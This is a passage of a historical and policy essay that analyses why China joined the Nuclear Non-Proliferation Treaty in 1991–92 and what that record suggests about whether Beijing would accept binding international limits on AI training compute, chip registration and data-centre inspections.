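China had rejected the treaty partly on behalf of developing countries, but more of them had been joining it. Medeiros lists Egypt, Uganda, Vietnam, North Korea, Colombia and Saudi Arabia among those that joined in the 1980s. The American status list shows that others followed while China was still deciding. Albania, which in 1971 had been the only country to vote with China against halting nuclear tests, acceded in September 1990. Zambia and Tanzania, which China had helped to link by railway in the 1970s, acceded in May and June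 1991. India, Pakistan, Brazil, Argentina and Algeria were still outside the treaty, but China could no longer claim to speak for most developing countries on this subject.

The third argument was that the spread of nuclear weapons endangered China. According to Medeiros, the view that the treaty could help prevent new nuclear states in East Asia, such as Japan or Taiwan, dates to a June 1988 article. In the spring of 1990 Zou Yunhua, a colonel and arms control expert, warned that weapon designs and manufacturing methods were leaking out and that equipment useful for making bombs was on sale around the world. She thought the treaty had "inadequacies" but had limited how many countries came close to having a bomb and how quickly.

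Fear of a Japanese or Taiwanese bomb is a weaker explanation for China's accession than it first appears, because accession placed no new duty on either. Japan had been a party since 1976, and Taipei said it would continue to abide by the treaty. But China's accession could help the treaty survive. The negotiators had given it an initial life of only 25 years, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, points out. In 1995 a majority of the parties would decide how long to extend it, and only parties could vote. If the treaty lapsed, Japan, which had an advanced civilian nuclear industry, would no longer be bound by it.

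Diplomatic records do not show how much this worried Chinese leaders. Kaifu told Li that Japan would not become a military power again, and the two governments agreed that neither threatened the other, according to The Japan Times (2022). Leaders trying to repair relations would have said this whatever their planners feared. The two sides also discussed Korea on the day China announced that it would join the NPT. The Chinese asked Japan to support North Korea's proposal for a nuclear-free zone on the peninsula, but Kaifu answered that what mattered most was for North Korea to carry out its inspection agreement with the IAEA, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Arms Control and Disarmament)* (1991).

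The articles by Chinese specialists are still the best evidence for the learning view in this episode. The first appeared a year before the Tiananmen killings, so the security argument cannot have been invented to repair the damage the killings did to China's reputation. Zou judged the treaty by whether it slowed the spread of weapons, whereas Chinese diplomats in the 1970s had judged it mainly by who wrote it and whom it favoured. Zhu also says that China realised in the 1980s that the treaty was good for peace and development.

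The leaders who made the decision may not have shared these views. In a Japanese record of the August talks, also in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the party leader Jiang Zemin called China's nuclear weapons defensive and said that having them "plays an important role in maintaining world peace". If the interpreter conveyed this accurately, Jiang's view was closer to the theory of deterrence that Chinese diplomats denounced in Geneva than to the case for abolition that China filed the following March.

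### Isolation and the French announcement

In Medeiros's account, the immediate cause was China's isolation after the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. Western governments and Japan imposed sanctions, and from early 1990 Chinese leaders tried to show that they were responsible members of the international community. For instance, China abstained when the Security Council authorised force against Iraq. Medeiros thinks this aim particularly influenced the senior leaders, for whom joining the NPT was controversial.

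China's nuclear exports were further damaging its image. When the Algerian reactor became public in April 1991, Senator Joseph Biden said that China was "rapidly becoming a rogue elephant among the community of nations". Promising to join the NPT was an obvious response. *China and Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* (2010), a master's thesis at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, concludes that China acceded mainly out of concern for its image, which had been harmed in part by its dealings with Algeria, Iran and Pakistan. The thesis also lists France's accession as a cause, but France acceded after China, so only its announcement that it would join can have had any effect.

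France's announcement that it would join the treaty threatened to leave China as the only declared nuclear power outside it. France had not told China in advance. Many observers concluded that the announcement forced China to join, but Medeiros argues that it only hastened a decision that was already inevitable. He points out that the Chinese debate had been going on for years.

Medeiros is right that France did not start the process, but the evidence does not show that China's accession was inevitable. China had discussed joining for more than three years and sent a delegation of observers without reaching a decision, then decided to join little more than two months after the French announcement. The officials he interviewed a decade later also had some reason to prefer an account in which China followed its own judgment. Without France, China might well have waited until closer to the 1995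 conference, when non-members would have had no vote on the treaty's future.

Zhan, a professor at Northeast Normal University in Changchun, gives a more flattering explanation. He argues that China's international standing rose after the Cold War and that arms control became an important platform for its dealings with other major powers. The second point is persuasive, because arms control gave American officials a reason to visit Beijing when contacts were otherwise strained. But in the summer of 1991 China's standing was still recovering from the damage of 1989, and Li made his announcement four months before the Soviet Union dissolved. China more likely joined to regain status than because its status had already risen.

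### Japanese loans and American reactors

Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit China after the killings. Japan provided about 70 per cent of the development aid China received and had suspended much of it in 1989. When Kaifu asked Li to join the treaty, Li immediately said that China would. Records released since then suggest a more complicated explanation than the apparent exchange of aid for accession.

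The two governments had reportedly agreed on the pledge before Kaifu arrived, according to the Wilson Center's *Kaifu Toshiki's August 1991 Visit to China*, so his request in the meeting gave Li an occasion to announce it. Jiang told Kaifu that the timing expressed trust in him. Japan may have influenced the decision before the visit, but Chinese officials had already hinted to Bartholomew in June that a decision was close.

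The aid had also resumed before the visit. A British Foreign and Commonwealth Office brief, *Chinese/Japanese Relations* (1991), describes a Japanese loan programme of 810 billion yen for 1990 to 1994, of which 129.6 billion was available in 1991. It adds that Japan had argued for easing the restrictions on China even before the Houston summit of July 1990. The programme was worth about $6 billion at 1991 exchange rates, so it was probably the same $6 billion of assistance that Medeiros reports the two sides discussed in August. The new money Kaifu announced included only $1.5 million for flood relief.

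China had good reason to keep its largest lender satisfied, but it was not trying to get a suspended loan restored. The political benefits of Kaifu's visit were probably more important. His visit weakened the diplomatic boycott, and the two governments agreed that the Japanese emperor would come to China in 1992. Japan also needed a visible result. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Political relations between Hong Kong, Japan and China* (1991) reports that the Japanese were glad when the British prime minister visited Beijing in September, because "they did not want to be alone on this issue". A Chinese promise on nuclear weapons made Kaifu's trip easier to defend to other governments.

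The other possible inducement was access to American reactors. China's nuclear industry supported accession because it still hoped to buy them. Medeiros writes that joining the NPT was a key condition for putting the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement into effect, but the law Congress passed in 1985 did not require this, and Congress had since suspended nuclear cooperation over Tiananmen. Accession might at most have made a future president more willing to certify China, so the hope of buying reactors was a poor reason for the leadership to act in 1991.

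Washington wanted China to join. The Los Angeles Times described this as a major goal of Bartholomew's visit in June, if not its main purpose. Congress was also debating whether to attach conditions to China's most-favoured-nation status, which gave Chinese goods ordinary tariff rates in the United States.

### Two ratings of the same decision

Medeiros lists China's NPT membership under the heading "No US Policy Influence". A University of Waikato thesis on China's arms control policy after the Cold War instead rates a range of foreign and domestic causes as strong, moderate, or weak but identifiable.

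| Proposed cause | Medeiros | Waikato thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Superpower arms cuts | Most important long-term reason | Not listed for the NPT |
| Wide acceptance of the treaty | Second long-term reason | Strong |
| Danger of proliferation, including in East Asia | Third long-term reason | Not listed |
| Access to American reactors | Fourth long-term reason; won over the nuclear industry | Mentioned but not rated |
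| Tiananmen | Isolation was the immediate cause | Western human rights pressure: strong |
| Japan | Affected the timing of the announcement | Moderate |
| France | Affected the timing only | Moderate |
| American pressure | No influence | Threat to trading status: weak |
| Domestic stability and the open-door economic policy | Not rated | Both strong |

Much of the disagreement comes from the two authors asking different questions. Medeiros wanted to know where American policy had changed Chinese conduct, so he set aside decisions he thought China would have made anyway. The Waikato author looked for links between China's foreign economic interests and its arms control policy, and so paid closer attention to loans and trade. Both think France and Japan helped determine when China acted, but Medeiros does not count influence on timing as a cause of the decision itself, while the Waikato author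 gives it a moderate rating.

They also used different evidence. Medeiros relied heavily on arms control officials, who would naturally remember arms control reasons. The Waikato author inferred motives from the pressures on Chinese leaders and argued that they saw Western criticism of their human rights record as a threat to stability at home. The British brief complicates this view. Kaifu raised human rights in Beijing less prominently than the British prime minister did a month later, yet China made its announcement to Kaifu. The announcement looks more like a reward for a government that was helping to end China's isolation than a concession to one that was pressing it hard.

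The Waikato thesis leaves superpower arms cuts out of its ratings of China's reasons for joining the NPT, which is hard to defend. The thesis rates these cuts as a strong reason for China's later participation in the test-ban talks, and Sha cites the agreements between the superpowers as a reason for China's change of position on the NPT.

Medeiros and the Waikato author both give ratings that don't quite match their own text. Medeiros rates American influence as nonexistent but lists the hope of getting American reactors among the reasons for accession, so "weak" would be a better rating. The Waikato author writes that Japanese aid and access to American trade and technology played "quite an important role", but rates the aid as moderate and the threat to China's trading status as weak.

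Szoja (2026), in *Chinese Nuclear Policy*, describes China as moving from "rule shaker", a state that contests international norms, to "rule taker", one that accepts them. She assumes that states support norms mainly when doing so serves their interests. Even if she is right, this does not help to choose between these causes, because safety from a Japanese bomb, a better reputation and cheap loans would all have served China's interests.

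Specialists had already published the case for joining in 1988, before the Tiananmen killings of June 1989 damaged China's reputation, so a wish to repair that reputation cannot alone explain the decision. But their arguments had not persuaded the leadership by the time of the killings or in the two years that followed. Most likely, superpower disarmament and the treaty's growing membership made joining acceptable to the leadership, and China's isolation after the killings then made it urgent. France's announcement that it would join and Japanese Prime Minister Kaifu's visit to Beijing probably explain why China announced its decision in August 1991.

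### What accession cost

The officials Medeiros interviewed said China gave up nothing by joining the treaty because it had already made equivalent promises. The Waikato author calls joining a significant compromise that eroded China's sovereignty and might limit its military development. The treaty's main obligations do not fully support either judgment.

The concern was that major powers might use the IAEA to intrude on China's sovereignty. But Article III of the treaty added no inspections to those China had already accepted in its 1988 agreement with the agency.

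Article VI, the promise to negotiate on disarmament, could in principle have affected China's arsenal, but the Acronym Institute notes that it fell far short of what most non-nuclear states had wanted. The article made it harder for China to argue that it had no duty to negotiate until the superpowers had disarmed further. Yet China's accession statement still made a conference of all the nuclear-weapon states conditional on the superpowers' progress in disarming, and no inspector or court was responsible for judging China's good faith.

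The Waikato paper also notes that China sacrificed a principle by joining. China had long demanded equal obligations for all states, but it now accepted a privileged place in a treaty that set different obligations for nuclear and non-nuclear states. In 1971 this might have damaged its standing in the third world. By 1992 most developing countries had accepted the same division, and China risked more embarrassment by staying out than by joining.

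The treaty mainly restricted the nuclear help China could give other countries. Article I bans helping any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons, including states outside the treaty, such as Pakistan. Giving Pakistan a bomb design, as China reportedly did in the early 1980s, would after March 1992 have violated a treaty with more than 140 other parties. Selling heavy water without safeguards, as China did to India in 1987, would also have been a breach, under Article III, paragraph 2.

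Li told Kaifu that China was already "(effectively) carrying it out", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, which would mean that accession required no further change in China's behaviour. Officials who said China gave up nothing by joining relied on the same claim, which the evidence does not fully support. China had sold the heavy water without safeguards after promising to require them, and its reported help to Pakistan had continued into the late 1980s. If China meant to comply, joining ruled out sales and favours that it had recently found useful.

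How far the treaty restricted China's nuclear exports was open to argument. It contains no list of controlled goods, does not require its parties to pass export laws, and has no enforcement procedure of its own. In late 1995 a subsidiary of China's state nuclear corporation sold Pakistan ring magnets that American officials believed were for its uranium-enrichment centrifuges. China's Foreign Ministry replied that China had never accepted the suppliers' list of controlled goods and that the magnets were not explicitly on it.

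The United States held up export loans for projects in China for about three months while the two governments negotiated. On 11 May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards, and American officials said China had confirmed to them that the promise covered ring magnets. Medeiros reports that after the dispute Chinese officials came to understand "assistance" more broadly, to include exchanges of experts and information as well as goods not on the control lists.

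## What the record suggests about Chinese acceptance of binding AI compute rules

The NPT restricted the nuclear help that China could give other countries but did not limit China's own arsenal. Binding rules on AI computing power would restrict what Chinese companies and the Chinese state could build at home. This difference limits what we can infer from the nuclear record about how Beijing would respond to such rules.

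### How compute rules would work

AI developers measure a training run, the process of producing a model from data, by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 40 per cent of that speed, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need about 32,000 of these chips running for ninety days to reach the cap. They would fill a large building and use as much electricity as a town, so other governments would have some chance of finding them.

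A cap could forbid runs above the threshold or require a licence for them. Chip registration would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, so that regulators could notice if somebody gathered enough for a forbidden run. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips against the register and check how they had been used. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to check this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, the developer would hand over a log of the run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched the snapshots.

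Each rule depends on the others. Without a register, a developer could split a large run among chips that nobody was counting. Governments have not yet put any of these rules into a treaty, though the campaign group ControlAI has proposed one that would require licences for large models and ban the most powerful ones for twenty years.

### China's AI diplomacy since 2023

Chinese officials have often warned about the dangers of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, collects many of these warnings in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That October, the Foreign Ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported UN discussions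 on an international institution to govern AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

MIRI chose these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, and they do show that. But none of the government statements in the memo accepts a limit on computing power or promises anything another state could check. Yi Zeng, a leader of China's AI safety institute, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, but he does not speak for the government.

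The 2025 white paper on arms control by China's State Council Information Office is the fullest official statement on military AI. In it, the government says that weapons must stay under human control and calls for an international framework open to all countries. It promises not to engage in an AI arms race but says it will develop military AI according to its own security needs, a standard by which only Beijing can judge whether it is racing. In the passage on AI, the government proposes no limits on chips or training and objects to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", a complaint that plainly covers American controls on chip exports.

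In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a forum for discussion, so taking part in either commits China to very little.

China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, among them Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, which makes it the closest China's AI diplomacy has come to a legal obligation. But the aims Xinhua reports in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) are general, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and do not include limits on compute.

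AI talks with the United States grew out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports an early round in September, during consultations on economic and trade issues. Days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Before the two presidents met again in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two governments would share methods of testing AI.

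At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence" but warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

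The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua did not mention it in its account of the meeting, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). American officials have relied on unpublished Chinese promises before, about Pakistan in 1985 and missile exports in 1992.

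### The argument for expecting gradual acceptance

China's route to the NPT suggests it might come to accept compute rules in stages. This is an inference, because Johnston, Medeiros and Wu do not extend their conclusions about weapons to AI.

China joined the NPT in March 1992, about twenty years after it took its UN seat. By then it had been in the Conference on Disarmament for twelve years and the IAEA for eight, and its safeguards agreement had been in force for two and a half years.

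| Stage | China's nuclear step | Years before joining the NPT | AI counterpart | Nearest step by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | UN seat, 1971 | 20 | Regular talks between governments on AI risks | US–China dialogue, agreed in September 2026 |
| Statement of principle | Zhao Ziyang's statement against proliferation, 1984 | 8 | A promise not to train AI beyond human control | General calls for human control |
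| Membership | Conference on Disarmament, 1980; IAEA, 1984 | 12; 8 | A seat beside the United States in a body with technical staff | World AI Cooperation Organization, signed in July 2026 |
| Voluntary inspection | Safeguards agreement, in force from 1989 | 2.5 | Inspections at data centres that China lists | None announced |
| Treaty | NPT, 1992 | 0 | Caps, a chip register and compulsory inspections | None |

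China's earlier nuclear steps made the later ones easier, although its path was not always orderly. By 1992 China had officials who understood the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it was already dealing with IAEA inspectors.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of China's nuclear industry to argue that an AI treaty should require competent regulators and outside verification instead of political independence. ControlAI's proposal would have each country set up a regulator independent of its politicians, which the essay describes as unrealistic in China. China's nuclear regulators are not independent, but the IAEA still carries out inspections alongside them.

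According to the essay, local officials might also protect AI companies that bring in investment. During the anti-smog campaign that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air-quality monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. China had a similar problem with its nuclear exporters in the early 1980s. Even a sincere promise from Beijing would not guarantee that every province kept it, so a compute treaty would need inspectors who could check the data centres themselves.

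The IAEA precedent is limited, though, because China can remove any plant from its list. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China signed in 1993, is a closer precedent for compute rules. It imposes the same ban on every member and allows inspections of commercial factories, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. According to the State Council Information Office, China had received 701 inspections under the convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. A government that accepts hundreds of inspections at industrial sites could in principle accept them at data centres. But chemical weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear missiles, while China's leaders want AI for both the economy and the armed forces.

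China also has more experts on AI safety today than it had on arms control in 1980. The leaders of its AI safety institute include Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Beijing had to build up its arms control expertise in Geneva, so it has a head start on AI. Having these experts is weaker evidence about policy, since Chinese leaders took about three years to act on their specialists' case for joining the NPT.

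Superpower disarmament helped make the NPT acceptable to those leaders. If the comparison holds, American restraint in AI would matter more than how many years China had spent in meetings. Wu similarly thinks that the United States should limit its own offensive and defensive nuclear forces if it wants China to reconsider its view of arms control, and that trying to shame Beijing into negotiating makes things worse. Because Trump has rejected global AI regulation, Chinese officials have little American restraint to point to.

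### Why a compute cap might be harder to accept than the NPT

Unlike the NPT, which put no ceiling on China's arsenal, a compute cap would limit China's computing power, and it might do so while China was behind in AI. National leaders often treat AI as an arms race and reason that a country that lags will lose its great-power status, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs briefing *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024).

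The design of a limit determines whether it would hurt the country that is behind. Suppose the largest American training runs used 10²⁷ operations and the largest Chinese runs used 10²⁶. If both countries accepted a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run, the United States would have to stop its largest runs, while China could carry on as before. If they instead froze the number of chips they owned, the American lead would remain. A government in China's position should prefer the cap to the freeze.

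The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, has published the argument that China wants AI arms control because it is behind, and that it intends to cheat. On this view, American courts would enforce the rules at home, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored them. The claimed motive is plausible for a uniform cap, but the record on cheating is more mixed. China's worst conduct, over Pakistan, took place where no inspector could go, which is a reason to insist on inspections and place little weight on declarations.

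A rule that applies equally to every country can still preserve one country's lead. The 1996 test-ban treaty bans all members from testing nuclear weapons, but Wu points out that the United States had by then carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. In his view, the ban held back China's weapons programme, especially its work on making warheads reliable and designing new ones. A uniform cap on training compute could have the same effect if American companies kept models they had already trained above the cap. Chinese negotiators would probably ask what would happen to those models before discussing the cap itself.

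China accepted a limit that left it behind when it signed the test ban, which is the best single answer to the claim that it never would. But it signed under heavy international pressure and has not ratified the treaty, and Wu thinks decades of test-ban diplomacy confirmed China's belief that powerful states restrict others once they have what they need. Bessent's comments on AI will not have eased that suspicion. In May 2026 he said he did not think there would be talks with China if China were leading, and that the United States would take its own best practices and values and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Qiao Guanhua accused the nuclear powers of much the same thing in 1971.

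China's current attitude to numerical limits is also discouraging. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China said it would not discuss the growth of its nuclear arsenal, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). Wu distinguishes limits on forces from measures that reduce the risk of accidental war. He says experts widely regard limits as unrealistic for now because China is so far behind. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 are risk-reduction measures. China has long been reluctant to accept such measures for nuclear weapons, so its agreement to an AI version is a real step, but it does not show that China is closer to accepting a cap.

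A cap would also be hard to inspect, because inspectors would have to be reasonably sure that they knew about every large data centre. China has never had to account for all of its nuclear material in this way. In its white paper, the government also invokes a principle it calls cyber sovereignty to claim jurisdiction over all information infrastructure and data within its territory. A state can invite inspectors without giving up jurisdiction, as China does at its chemical plants. But a single data centre may hold commercial secrets, personal data and military work, so China would have more to hide from inspectors there than at a chemical plant.

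### China as a founder of institutions

In the 1980s China entered bodies whose rules other governments had written, and it had to accept the IAEA's inspection system largely unchanged. In the World AI Cooperation Organization, China is the host and leading founder, and no existing rules oblige it to accept inspections. It can gain influence and the goodwill of developing countries there without facing the questions that the United States and the IAEA put to it in 1984.

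China has also become more assertive in the older institutions. In *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*, Meier and Staack (2022) describe it as pursuing its own interests at the August 2022 NPT review conference. They think arms control will work better if China participates constructively. But a more assertive country is less likely to learn from an institution in the way Johnston describes, by copying more experienced members.

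Founding an institution could also make binding rules easier for China to accept. China has cared since the 1970s about who writes a treaty, and the 2025 white paper still rejects rules made by "certain country blocs" and calls for the UN to take the lead. China might therefore accept a compute limit from the UN or an institution based in Shanghai, even if it would refuse the same limit from the United States. Such a limit would do little to slow the development of the most advanced AI unless the United States accepted it too.

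### The problem of time

China joined the NPT eight years after it joined the IAEA. An AI treaty that took as long would arrive too late, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the amount they needed halved every year, after eight years they could train an equally capable model with 1/256 of the original operations, and an unchanged cap would no longer stop them. A cap on training also would not cover the extra compute developers can give a model to improve its answers when people use it.

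The nuclear intervals are a poor basis for a forecast, however, because they include the last years of Mao's rule, and because the leadership decided to join the NPT within about four years of first debating it. With AI, China took less than three years from its governance initiative to a signed agreement on a new organisation. It can move quickly through the stages that demand little of it, but the nuclear record contains no example of China moving as fast on a limit that would hold back its own programme.

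The offer of foreign technology could again help persuade China to accept binding rules. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that China is more likely to keep an AI treaty while it still struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers, because it has more to lose from being cut off from foreign technology. That incentive weakens as its own industry catches up. The United States might offer chips if China registered them and reported their locations, much as it once offered reactors in return for promises about exports. But Chinese officials who remember the twelve-year wait for those reactors would probably want the chips delivered as China met each condition.

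A deal of this kind would also depend on the wider relationship between the United States and China. In 1992 China walked out of the five-power talks on arms sales because the United States had sold fighter aircraft to Taiwan. Gallagher wrote in 2019 that the first Trump administration's trade war had made nuclear talks with China much harder. The AI dialogue is even more vulnerable to trade disputes, since it began alongside trade negotiations and the US treasury secretary has been its main public advocate.

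### Signs to watch for

If Beijing proposed a specific number, as Huang Hua did with 50 per cent in 1982, that would be an early sign of serious interest in compute rules. If a Chinese official named the size of training run that states should forbid, other governments could check whether Chinese companies were near it. A threshold far above anything planned in China would be much weaker evidence of interest than one that a Chinese company was about to cross.

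China would strengthen the case for gradual acceptance if it used the incident channel to report a serious failure at a Chinese company before foreigners discovered it. Publishing the promise on military AI in its own words would also strengthen the case, as would continuing the dialogue after a new American arms sale to Taiwan. An offer to open some civilian data centres would repeat the voluntary step of 1985. Its value would depend on whether it included the largest training sites and whether China could remove them at will.

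The sceptics' case would be stronger if Chinese officials refused even technical talks on verification until the United States lifted its chip export controls or reduced its own computing power. It would also be stronger if the Shanghai organisation spent its first years on training courses and development aid and never discussed limits. A domestic law requiring Chinese companies to register chips or large training runs would be harder to interpret. It would give Beijing the means to carry out a treaty, but Beijing might want the same information simply to control its own companies.

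The evidence would be stronger if an agreement with other states led the Chinese government to stop a training run that a Chinese company wanted and could afford.
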